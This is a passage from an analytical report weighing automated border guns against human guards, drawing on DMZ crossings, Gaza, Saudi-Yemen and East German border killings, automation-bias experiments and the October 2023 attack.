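He is right that most refugees take another route. CBS News' *North Korean soldier crosses border in suspected defection* reports that 236 North Koreans arrived in the South in 2024 and that most defectors go to China first. But a few cross directly. The Korea Times' *1 NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026) reports that two soldiers and two civilians did so between June 2025 and June 2026. Both civilians came in July 2025, one over the central front and the other through the Han River estuary, west of the land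 border.

The first soldier crossed in October 2025. The Korea Times reports that he walked down a path on the east coast, while Yun (2026), in *North Korean soldier defects across Cheorwon border*, places his crossing near Cheorwon, on the central front. The second soldier, who was unarmed and in his early twenties, crossed near Cheorwon on 23 June 2026. South Korean troops detected him with thermal devices, tracked him and guided him across safely, and he told them he wanted to defect.

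North Korean troops cross much more often, usually without going far. In April 2024 they began clearing vegetation, laying mines and building fences along the demarcation line. They crossed it repeatedly during this work in 2024 and 2025, including 17 times in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026). The South Korean military reported no crossings in 2026 until mid-August, and then the number rose sharply. The monthly figures below come from the military, partly through an opposition legislator, and appear in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026).

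| Period | Reported crossings by North Korean troops |
|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 17 |
| January to July 2026 | 0 |
| August 2026 | about 20 |
| September 2026 | about 30 |
| October 2026 | about 30 |
| November 2026, to the 27th | about 10 |

South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff linked the August crossings to fortification work in unfinished areas and did not see them as a sign of unusual activity, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean troops cross MDL more than 20 times in August* (2026). But sources cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Border tension grows as North Korean soldiers cross MDL* said the men were armed and possibly on patrol. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean troops crossed military line more than 20 times* describes small groups that repeatedly crossed and went back after South Korean troops fired warning shots.

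Some of these soldiers may not have known they had crossed. Markers from 1953 have shifted or disappeared, and in places North Korea, South Korea and the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice on the southern side, disagree about where the line runs. A gun's software would have to use one version of the line. If it used South Korea's, the gun could fire at a North Korean patrol that had not crossed the line on North Korea's map.

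At least some crossings were hostile. On 21 September 2026 mines in the southern half of the zone injured three South Korean soldiers, two of them seriously. A joint investigation concluded that North Korea had deliberately placed the mines there, which North Korea denies. The soldiers were clearing a route for an inspection by South Korea and the United Nations Command, which shows that the people who guard the zone also have to enter it on foot.

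### What a gun would have done

South Korea's rules of engagement limit which of these people its troops may shoot. Troops broadcast a warning when North Koreans approach the demarcation line and fire warning shots when they cross it. The troops may, in principle, fire directly at them only if they then advance more than 50 metres farther south.

Velez-Green claimed only that people in the zone are combatants, so the armed patrols arguably do not contradict him. But South Korea's commanders plainly do not want to kill a patrol that turns back. If an automated gun killed one, the killing would be unintended, even if the gun had correctly identified them as enemy soldiers. The table compares what South Korea did with what two kinds of automated gun would have done if these people had come within range.

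| Who entered | South Korea's response | Gun that treats everyone as an enemy | Gun that also warns people and recognises raised hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, July 2025 | Accepted a defector | Shoots a refugee | Holds fire if the refugee hears, understands and obeys |
| Unarmed soldier, June 2026 | Tracked him and guided him across | Shoots a defector | Holds fire if he hears, understands and obeys |
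| Armed patrols, 2025 and 2026 | Usually fired warning shots, and the patrols left | Shoots soldiers who would have left | Shoots them unless it also recognises a retreat |
| South Korean soldiers clearing a route, September 2026 | Had sent them there | Shoots its own side | Shoots them unless it knows who they are |

The patrols are the hardest case for the more careful gun, because a soldier who turns back after a warning shot keeps his rifle and does not raise his hands. Velez-Green writes that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender and can fire at people who do not surrender, but he does not say whether it can recognise retreat. Engineers could program a gun to let people leave, perhaps by checking whether they are moving north, but they would have to decide how long it should wait before firing at a man who has stopped, or who is crawling because he has stepped on a mine.

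The gun's position also limits whom it can kill. The southern edge of the zone is nominally 2 kilometres from the demarcation line, so an SGR-A1 there could not reach a patrol that had strayed 50 metres across the line. It could hit only people who had walked at least 1.2 kilometres into the South's half. The three people known to have reached the South by land between June 2025 and June 2026 were all defectors, so on that record, the only people such a gun could have shot were people South Korea wanted to let in. The record may be incomplete, because it would not include undetected infiltrators.

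A gun close to the line would instead face the patrols, which crossed about 90 times between mid-August and late November 2026. If the gun had killed one man at each crossing, about 90 people would have died. The actual number would probably have been lower, because North Korea would have kept its patrols away after the first few deaths, or fired back. But even a few deaths would be hard to justify when warning shots were already sending the patrols home.

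The gun could offset some of this harm by stopping people who lay mines. That depends on why nobody stopped them in 2026. If the guards did not see them, better sensors would have helped with or without automated fire. If the guards saw them and held back, the reason was probably the rules of engagement, which South Korea could change without buying an automated gun.

The zone may well have been emptier when Velez-Green wrote, nine years before North Korea began the work that brought its soldiers to the line. But an army that had installed guns because of his argument would have had to notice the change and alter the guns' settings. The number of people near the line may rise again, since the Joint Chiefs think North Korea could finish its fortifications as early as 2028, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that many guards could then be stationed close to the line.

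### What already deters North Korea

Two large armies face each other across the zone, with artillery, mines and obstacles on both sides, and the United States keeps forces in the South. North Korea did not invade in the 57 years between the armistice and the reported trial of the SGR-A1 robot in 2010, so the absence of an invasion since then is no evidence that the robot helped. An assessor needs to estimate how much deterrence automated fire would add to these existing forces and defences.

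Velez-Green gives reasons to expect the guns to add some deterrence but does not measure how much. He reasons soundly that a defence that reacts faster should be harder to break through, but the room for improvement may be small. If North Korea's leaders already expected an invasion to fail 19 times in 20, the best possible gun could raise their expected chance of failure by only 5 percentage points. A war in Korea would be so deadly that even a small reduction in its likelihood could outweigh the deaths of a few defectors a year. A proposal should therefore not simply assume the size of that reduction. If a supporter claims that the guns cut the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, that claim could decide the whole comparison, yet no border record could confirm it.

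The time saved by automated fire matters less for small incursions. A man walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to cover 2 kilometres, and he would need longer in a mined forest. An operator who sees him near the line has plenty of time to look at the picture, speak to him through a loudspeaker and consult a superior. Automated fire has an advantage against a sniper or a mass assault, so the evidence for it should be about those attacks.

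A machine that never tires can still fail. According to StrategyPage, South Korean soldiers tried to use a remote-controlled heavy machine gun during a 2020 incident with North Korean troops, but could not because of a "system problem". A defence with very few soldiers has fewer people to take over when a weapon fails.

Warning shots in 2026 made each patrol go back but did not stop others from coming. This could seem to support a deadlier response, and the legislator who released the crossing figures called for firmer action. However, reported crossings fell by about two-thirds from October to November, although the Joint Chiefs said that their procedures had not changed. If the army had installed automated guns on 1 November, people would probably have credited the guns with the fall.

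### Questions for any controlled environment

Anyone who claims that a zone is empty should be able to produce a list of the people who have entered it in the last ten years, with the date, place and reason for each entry and what happened to them. Ten years is long enough to include some changes in the other side's behaviour, which a single quiet year would miss. The list should include people whom guards turned back and the defending army's own patrols, repair crews and inspectors. The assessor should then mark who would have come within range of the proposed gun and whom the existing rules would have allowed guards to shoot.

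If the list is short, the assessor should ask why. A fence keeps out attackers as well as harmless people, so it can reduce the number of people in the zone without raising the share who are attackers. South Korea also does not control all of the obstacles. Yun reports that North Korea's fortifications are partly meant to stop its own people from defecting. If North Korea's government collapsed or a war began, guards might abandon those fences and thousands of civilians might head south, just when South Korea was most likely to have its guns switched on.

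The proposal should also state whose map defines the zone and what a person must do to avoid being shot. A frightened man at night may not hear a loudspeaker over the wind, and a man wounded by a mine may be unable to raise both arms or walk back. The designers should test the gun with people in those conditions as well as with healthy soldiers who know the correct gesture.

Finally, the proposal should name the officer responsible for deciding that the zone is no longer controlled, the events that require switching the guns to human approval, and how long the switch would take. For Korea, the first patrol in August 2026 would have been a reasonable trigger, and a second patrol could have followed within a day or so.

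## Judging what a human decision-maker would change

Requiring human approval before a gun fires saves lives only if the person would refuse some shots that the machine would have fired. People also shoot when a machine would not. An assessor has to estimate how often each happens.

### The case for removing the human

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His main reason is that a robot need not fire to protect itself. A guard who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could get him killed. Designers can have a robot wait until a weapon is in view, because waiting too long would risk the robot rather than a guard's life.

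Arkin adds that a robot feels no anger when a comrade dies, does not tire on a night watch, and does not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly wrecking their property. He predicts what future machines could do in narrow tasks, and he compares them with real soldiers instead of ideal ones.

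In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The argument that a machine can hold its fire because it need not protect itself is weaker for a sentry gun than for a robot searching a house. Raiders can open a gap in the border by destroying the gun, so its owners may want it to shoot first. A remote operator is also out of danger, so removing fear does not require automated fire. Unlike that operator, an automated gun applies the same rule every time, but this is an advantage only if the rule is good.

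### The case for keeping one

A guard can show mercy by sparing someone the rules allow him to shoot, such as an enemy soldier who is plainly lost. A machine can do this only in circumstances its designers anticipated. A guard can also understand a situation that nobody foresaw. If 40 villagers climb towards the fence to escape a flooding river, he can see why they have come, while software may detect only that 40 people are approaching.

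Doubt is useful because a person who is unsure can wait, shout a question or wake his sergeant. Engineers can program a gun to hold fire when its confidence score is low, but software sometimes gives a high score to a scene unlike anything in its training, and the gun would then fire when it should hold fire.

The last argument is that human guards can refuse unlawful orders. A government that wants its guards to shoot refugees needs many people to obey, but with automated guns it needs only the few who set them and switch them on. Arkin has proposed software that would block unlawful shots. This could restrain a rogue operator, but a government that wants to kill refugees can have the software changed.

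### Borders where people pulled the trigger

Palestinians in Gaza began weekly protests at the fence with Israel on 30 March 2018 and continued them into 2019. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019) covers them to the end of 2018. The commission found that 189 Palestinians died at the protest sites and that Israeli forces killed 183 of them, including 35 children, with live ammunition. It identified 29 of the dead as members of armed groups and could not determine whether another 18 were. Live fire wounded 6,106 people. Four Israeli soldiers were injured at the protests. Israel did not give the commission access or information, so the commission based its figures largely on hospital records, interviews and video.

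Fear and fatigue are poor explanations for shooting on this scale. The army had prepared for the protests by posting more than 100 sharpshooters, some on earth mounds behind the fence and coils of barbed wire. Its rules of engagement apparently allowed live fire against an imminent threat to life, but they also allowed snipers to shoot "main inciters" in the legs to keep a crowd from crossing. Israel's Supreme Court approved the rules without seeing them. Israeli commanders regarded a crossing as a potential imminent threat, partly because militants might be in the crowd. The commission applied a much stricter test, under which a threat is imminent only if it is seconds away.

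The wounds suggest how many deaths a more accurate shooter might have prevented. About 80 per cent of the wounded were hit in the legs, which was the aim of the rule on inciters. Of the people shot mainly in the leg, 12 died and 4,903 survived (a death rate of about 0.2 per cent). Of those shot in the head, neck or torso, 171 died and 576 survived (23 per cent). If a machine had hit all 6,289 casualties in the leg, about 15 would have died at the death rate for leg wounds, instead of 183.

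That is a point in favour of machines, but it assumes that the shots to the head and body resulted from bad aim. Some soldiers may have aimed there, since the rules allowed lethal force against anyone taking part in an armed attack. The machine would still have shot more than 6,000 people. A rule that limited live fire to threats only seconds away would probably have prevented most of those injuries, whether soldiers or machines were firing.

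On the border between Saudi Arabia and Yemen, the guards' conduct was worse. Human Rights Watch's *They Fired on Us Like Rain* (2023) concludes that Saudi guards killed at least hundreds, and possibly thousands, of Ethiopian migrants between March 2022 and June 2023. Its researchers interviewed 42 people, who described 28 attacks with mortars and other explosive weapons. Ten of them estimated that at least 655 of the 1,278 migrants in 11 crossings, about half, had died. A Saudi government source called the allegations "unfounded", according to CBS News' *They fired on us like rain*.

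The death rate of one half cannot be used as q, the share of all crossing attempts that end in death, because the estimates come from people who were running for their lives and cover only large groups that came under fire. In nine other crossings by a total of 1,630 people, witnesses knew of 281 survivors. Some of the remaining 1,349 may also have survived, because Saudi guards detained some survivors of such attacks.

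Arkin's explanation fits these killings badly as well. Some attacks lasted for hours or days, and migrants told Human Rights Watch that guards at close range asked which limb they would prefer to have shot, then fired at it. The guards didn't lack information either, since many migrants saw cameras following them from the Saudi side. A machine would not have been cruel in this way, but whether it would have killed fewer people depends on why the guards were shooting. An automated gun with lawful settings would have spared most of the victims if the guards were breaking their orders, but if they were carrying out a policy, the gun would have been set to carry it out too, perhaps more thoroughly. Human Rights Watch has not established that such a policy existed, but asked the government to revoke any policy, "whether explicit or de facto", of using lethal force on migrants.

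Before 2022 the same border force appeared to shoot migrants occasionally and detain them in large numbers, but later it killed them systematically. People made the decisions in both periods, so the presence of a human cannot explain the difference.

In East Germany, human guards did some good under a bad order. Some deliberately shot wide of escapers, even though guards who failed to shoot faced punishment and their families could suffer too. It is hard to say how many did this, because much of the testimony comes from men on trial for killing escapers, who had good reason to claim that they had tried to miss. Marksmanship tests required a guard to hit two moving targets at 200 metres with four shots, so a long burst that hit nobody suggests a deliberate miss, but darkness and nerves also make people miss.

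Desertions are easier to count than refusals to shoot. About 2,500 East German guards escaped to the West between 1961 and 1989, and the authorities caught and imprisoned roughly 5,500 others who tried. Some only wanted to live in the West, so not all of them were refusing to shoot. To prevent desertion, commanders kept friends off the same patrol, changed the pairings, and ordered guards to shoot a colleague who ran. About one officer in ten and one enlisted man in thirty informed for the secret police. The SM-70 tripwire mines required none of these precautions. The guards still killed 50 people on the inner German border after August 1961, so the possibility of refusal reduced the killing but did not prevent it.

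### Why the order can matter more than the shooter

An invented example shows how orders and shooters interact. It uses the busy stretch of border from the earlier example, where 990 harmless people and 10 attackers appear in a year. Suppose that human guards ordered to shoot everyone disobey or miss half the time, and that guards ordered to shoot only attackers wrongly shoot one harmless person in ten out of fear or haste. The automated gun obeys either order, but mistakes 5 per cent of harmless people for attackers.

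| Order | Harmless people shot by the automated gun | Harmless people shot by human guards |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot anyone who crosses | 990 | 495 |
| Shoot only attackers | 49.5 | 99 |

With these figures, giving the good order instead of the bad one spares about 940 people from death or injury if the gun is firing and 396 if the guards are. Replacing the guards with the gun spares 49.5 people under the good order, because it removes the harm that bad guards would do. Under the bad order, the replacement adds 495 deaths or injuries, because human guards would have given some protection against that order.

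South Korea's troops turned patrols back with warning shots in 2026 under rules that severely limited direct fire, while Saudi guards reportedly shelled unarmed families. Those borders differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. But an assessor should read the rules of engagement before the gun's specification. Those rules can also change, since a gun may outlast the government that bought it and the next government might set different rules for its use.

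### Whether a person catches the machine's mistakes

Putting a person in the loop is supposed to combine the machine's alertness with human judgment. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The British inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later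 found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators learned in training to trust the software.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. One of their case studies is Army and Navy air defence. The Patriot crews had help from software, time to refuse and a strong reason not to hit their own side, but they had no other source of information good enough to make them doubt the screen.

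Experiments point to the same weakness. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

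When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The 423 participants in the second experiment did so in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. When the robot agreed, participants became more confident, although its agreement carried no information. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is some sign of mercy. The participants were not soldiers, and the task did not resemble real targeting.

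Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin obtained much lower figures from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They repeated an experiment from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which had tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment.

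In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those rates include trials in which the advice was correct, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their advantage, though the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians also had more reason to take advice, because they were worse at telling the aircraft apart. They had got only 52 per cent of the practice questions right, little better than guessing, compared with the cadets' 77 per cent.

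Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change, which probably makes it a poor measure of distrust.

The two sets of experiments probably gave different results because the West Point cadets could check the advice. In the easier rounds they could compare the aircraft on the screen with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for two-thirds of a second. An operator with a clear image of a man holding a rake can also check the advice, but one who sees only a few warm pixels from something 2 kilometres away can't, so his approval adds little.

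Cadets also changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer's exaggerated accuracy figure might mislead trained operators more than untrained ones. Michael Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

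On the busy stretch of border, the gun selects 49.5 harmless people a year. If an operator accepted wrong selections as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, about 4 of those people would be shot. The number would be about 9 at the civilians' rate, and 29 or 33 at the rates in the two robot experiments. Human approval could therefore prevent roughly a third to nine-tenths of the mistakes. The calculation mainly shows how uncertain the benefit is, because it uses laboratory rates and assumes that the operator would have judged correctly without the machine.

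An operator could become less careful after the machine has worked well for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Their own experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether an operator overlooks something when the machine raises no alarm, such as a child walking behind the man it has selected.

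Advice can sway moral judgment as well as perception. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. They made up about half of each group, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered the questions again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a supervisor's decision to spare someone may depend partly on what the system recommends.

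Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it, not autonomy itself. This is not an argument for removing the operator from a border gun. An automated gun fires at everyone it selects, just as it would with an operator who approved everything. If nothing else changes, then, adding even a badly biased operator can only reduce the number of wrongful shots. But other things often do change. Engineers may set the gun to select more people because somebody will check, and a government may put it on a busier border than it would have risked without an operator. If so, a careless operator can result in more wrongful shots than having no operator at all.

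Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. A sentry system could do this by alerting the operator that someone is there and hiding its classification until he has entered his own, which would add only a few seconds.

### Why a supervisor is usually too late

A person on the loop has to notice that the gun has selected someone, understand that the selection is wrong, and send the order to stop. Suppose these steps take one second, three seconds and one second. If the gun fires one second after selecting its target, the order arrives four seconds after firing starts. At ten rounds a second, a machine gun will have fired about 40 rounds by then. Faster reflexes would not help much, because understanding an unfamiliar scene takes longer than pressing a button.

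Designers can give the supervisor time to intervene by having the gun warn the person for 15 seconds before firing. However, guns are usually allowed to fire without approval because approval takes too long. If the gun can wait 15 seconds, there is generally time to ask for approval, and if it can't, the supervisor cannot prevent the first shot.

The two arrangements also differ when the operator doesn't respond because they are asleep, distracted or dealing with another alarm. A gun that needs approval does not fire in that case, but one that only allows a veto does. This difference matters most when the operator is busiest.

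If people cross in groups, a supervisor can still save lives by stopping the gun after its first mistake. Ethiopian migrants crossed in groups of up to 200, so a supervisor who acted quickly could have saved most of a group. But it is hard for him to recognise the mistake, because he sees a body on the ground and a label marking the person as hostile, and he may not learn the truth until a patrol reaches the spot.

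### Comparing four arrangements

The more guns each person controls, the less attention each decision receives. An operator's workload is the number of guns multiplied by the alarms per gun and the time each alarm takes. With 20 guns, four alarms an hour from each and 30 seconds per alarm, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If a storm doubles the alarms, each hour brings 80 minutes of work, so the operator must either check less carefully or leave some alarms unanswered. The table shows how this and the other limits vary between arrangements.

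| Arrangement | Time to decide | Information available | Weapons per person | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on the spot | Seconds if he is in danger, often minutes if not | What he sees and hears, answers to his questions, local knowledge | One | Can hold fire or miss on purpose, but may face punishment |
| Remote operator | Usually longer, since he is not in danger | Camera images, perhaps sound and a loudspeaker | Few, since he can aim only one at a time | Can hold fire, but the system may record it |
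| Human in the loop | As long as the gun waits for an answer | The same images, with the machine's judgment already attached | Several | Can refuse each shot, but has to contradict the machine |
| Human on the loop | Only the delay between selection and firing | The same, often spread over many screens | Many | Can only veto, and the gun fires if he does nothing |

The guard on the spot has the best information and the most freedom, but Arkin's argument applies most strongly to him because he is the only decision-maker whose own life is at risk. A remote operator avoids that danger but still has to decide for himself whether there is reason to shoot.

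Remote control makes disobedience more visible, though. An East German guard could miss on purpose and blame the dark. An operator whose gun calculates its own aim and records video would find that hard, so he would have to refuse openly. The recording deters cruelty like that reported in Saudi Arabia when orders are lawful, but when they are unlawful it helps the commander find the guards who are sparing people.

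### How to recognise nominal control

Later checks on legality will depend on whether a human really controls the weapon. Records of past alarms can show this in a way that an organisation chart cannot. Approval rates at or near 100 per cent and decisions made within a few seconds both suggest that the operator is only confirming the machine's choice.

An assessor can interpret the approval rate only by comparing it with the share of alarms that should have led to a shot. On the quiet stretch in the earlier example, only 2 per cent of the people the gun selects are harmless, so a careful operator would approve about 98 per cent. On the busy stretch, 84 per cent are harmless, so an operator who approves 98 per cent is hardly checking.

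A record with no refusals can be judged in the same way. If 5 per cent of the gun's selections are wrong and the operator catches every one, the chance that he refuses none of the first 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A record of 100 approvals and no refusals therefore strongly suggests that the gun's error rate is well below 5 per cent, or that the operator is not catching its mistakes. The assessor should also find out what happened to operators who did refuse. If their commanders disciplined them, other operators will have learned to approve.

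Decision times should come from the system's own logs. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, citing later reporting, and think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving operators longer would have changed little, because commanders had made the permissive decision. Even accurate decision times need to be compared with how long the relevant checks take. Calling out to a man and waiting for his reply takes perhaps 20 seconds, so an operator who typically approves within three seconds cannot have done it.

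Records from a quiet border may contain too few alarms to judge the operator's decisions. The army can then insert recorded scenes of shepherds, repair crews and surrendering soldiers into his normal shift, with the machine wrongly marking them as hostile and the gun disconnected. By the 3 ÷ n rule for testing guns, the operator would have to refuse to fire in all 30 of 30 such scenes to show that he probably approves firing in fewer than one in ten.

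## Checking how the weapon behaves under attack and in a crisis

A border can be quiet because the enemy has given up or because he is still preparing. An assessor who estimates deterrence from quiet years needs to know which. The assessor also needs to know what the defenders did in those years, because commanders who trust a weapon may send their soldiers elsewhere.

Suppose that automated guns halve the yearly chance of a mass attack, from 2 per cent to 1, and that the army then withdraws most of its troops, so that an attack kills 1,000 people instead of 300. Average deaths from such attacks, which belong in T, would rise from 6 a year to 10. Because such attacks are rare, a run of quiet years would not reveal the problem.

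The yearly chance may also grow. A gun in a fixed position covers the same ground every day, so an attacker can spend years studying it and choose when to attack.

### The guns on the Gaza fence

The Israeli arms maker Rafael tested the first prototype of its Sentry-Tech gun station in 2004, according to Defense Update's *Lethal Presence*. The army began installing these remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border in about 2008. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007) described "automated kill zones", although an operator had to fire each gun. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* explains that the army wanted to stop exposing patrols to ambushes and snipers, and that it kept infantry in reserve.

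StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) claimed that nobody who attacked the fence had ever "succeeded, and survived". Even if that was true, the attackers came in small groups, so their failure did not show how the fence would perform against thousands of people.

After the 2014 war exposed a large network of tunnels into Israel, the government built a new barrier and in 2021 presented it as a smart border with robots and autonomous systems. An investigation by the television channel N12, summarised in the Jerusalem Post, found that only 2.4 per cent of the budget of roughly 5 billion shekels went on the fence above ground. An officer told N12 that the fence was only supposed to delay attackers by 15 minutes. Others said that the army had rejected more powerful guns as too expensive and that two robots patrolled only when journalists came. The Defence Ministry replied that the barrier had disrupted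 more than 30 tunnels and given early warning, and that the army had asked for a fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives.

### The attack of October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, which draws on the army's inquiries, counts 671 soldiers in the border area that morning, while Israel Noticias gives 767. On either figure, the first wave of 1,175 attackers outnumbered the soldiers. By noon about 5,500 people had entered Israel through 114 openings in the fence.

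The army had planned for a much smaller attack. Ynet reports that its regional headquarters had assumed a worst case of about 70 attackers coming from two places. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, reports that the army planned for up to eight crossing points, but the attackers used more than 60 routes. The army's inquiry considered the number of troops reasonable given what the planners had assumed.

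*The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023), an analysis for the Middle East Institute, reports that Hamas disabled some of the remote-controlled guns from a distance early in the attack, while disrupting cameras and communications. Soldiers who depended on those cameras and signals could no longer see what was happening or call for help.

According to JNS, the army now believes that Hamas had been drawing up plans since 2016 to break the Gaza Division, the formation guarding the border. Military intelligence obtained the plans in 2022 and dismissed them as unrealistic. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes a captured manual that set out the weaknesses and daily routine of one border base. The army let about half of the combat troops there go home at weekends, and the attack came on a Saturday.

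Israeli leaders had taken the lack of a major ground attack as a sign that Hamas did not want one. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes an army summary that calls this assumption incorrect. DW reports that Israel believed it had badly weakened Hamas in the fighting of 2021. A deterrence estimate based on attempted crossings would have supported the same mistake because it would not have counted preparations for an attack.

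These findings come mostly from the army's own inquiries. According to Ynet, a later review rated 9 of the 25 inquiries thorough and 5 unfit to learn from. It rated the inquiry into how the army planned to defend the border as thorough, but the one into the Operations Division as unfit to learn from. Much of the published timeline comes from the operations staff, so the exact times and troop numbers are less reliable than the finding that the army had planned for a small raid. Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’* also reports that some people in the army find the inquiries contradictory.

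### Over-reliance and what it means for automated fire

The Gaza case is strong evidence that a technical barrier can weaken a border by making its defenders overconfident. According to Ynet's account of the inquiry, the barrier created a false sense of security and led the army to keep fewer troops there. In the N12 report, the army's former chief engineering officer, who investigated the barrier, compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940.

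It is less clear how much of the reduction in troops was due to the barrier. The army was also giving priority to the West Bank, and Carchidi thinks either concern could have come first. He argues that the equipment mostly worked as designed and that commanders misjudged how far it could replace soldiers. The officials who spoke to N12 partly disagree, saying that much of the promised technology never existed, but on both accounts the army relied on the barrier for something it could not do.

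The case provides much less evidence about automated fire, because people fired these guns. Supporters of automation could even cite it in their favour, since Velez-Green expected automated fire to help most when many intrusions at once overwhelm the operators, which is close to what happened. An automated gun that had lost contact with its command centre could have gone on firing, provided its sensors and power still worked. But automation does not make a gun harder to destroy. To judge how much automation would have helped, an assessor would need to know how many stations still worked at each breach, and whether their operators lacked a connection, a clear picture or permission to shoot.

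Continued fire might also have killed hostages. Army headquarters had a report of two hostages at the Erez crossing by 7.26, yet at 9.40 commanders authorised fighter jets to kill anyone moving within a kilometre of the fence. A gun that fires at everyone follows the same rule. Even if almost everyone in that strip was an attacker, the order endangered any hostages the attackers were taking across it.

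### What Israel has changed

Israel has responded to the October 7 attack by adding technology and examining its own failures more closely. According to JNS, the army's review found that the air force had developed no response to low-flying threats. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, has since set out the steps needed to prevent a similar collapse.

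Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a large arms maker, has demonstrated to army commanders a border system that combines sensors, ground robots, and reconnaissance and armed drones. CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* reports IAI's claims that the system is highly survivable and has passed tests simulating complex attacks. Israel also plans a barrier along its roughly 420-kilometre border with Jordan, at a cost of about 5.5 billion shekels.

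IAI calls its system autonomous but does not say in its announcement who approves firing, so the announcement is not evidence that Israel has moved to automated shooting. The system needs only a small team of operators. If the army therefore stations fewer soldiers nearby, it could repeat the mistake it made with the fence.

### Automatic responses between states

Hamas wanted a battle on 7 October, but two governments facing each other across a border may both want to avoid one. An automatic gun can make a battle between them more or less likely.

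The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up a choice can strengthen a threat. An enemy may doubt a threat that would also hurt the defender if carried out, because he expects the defender to back down. If the defender has made it impossible to back down, the enemy has to decide whether to start the fight.

Suppose that seizing a strip of land is worth 10 to an attacker, and that he loses 40 if the defender responds. If he thinks the defender's leaders will probably hesitate and puts the chance of a response at 10 per cent, the attack is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to him. If an automatic response raises that chance to 90 per cent, the attack is worth −35, and he does not attack. He breaks even when the chance of a response is 20 per cent.

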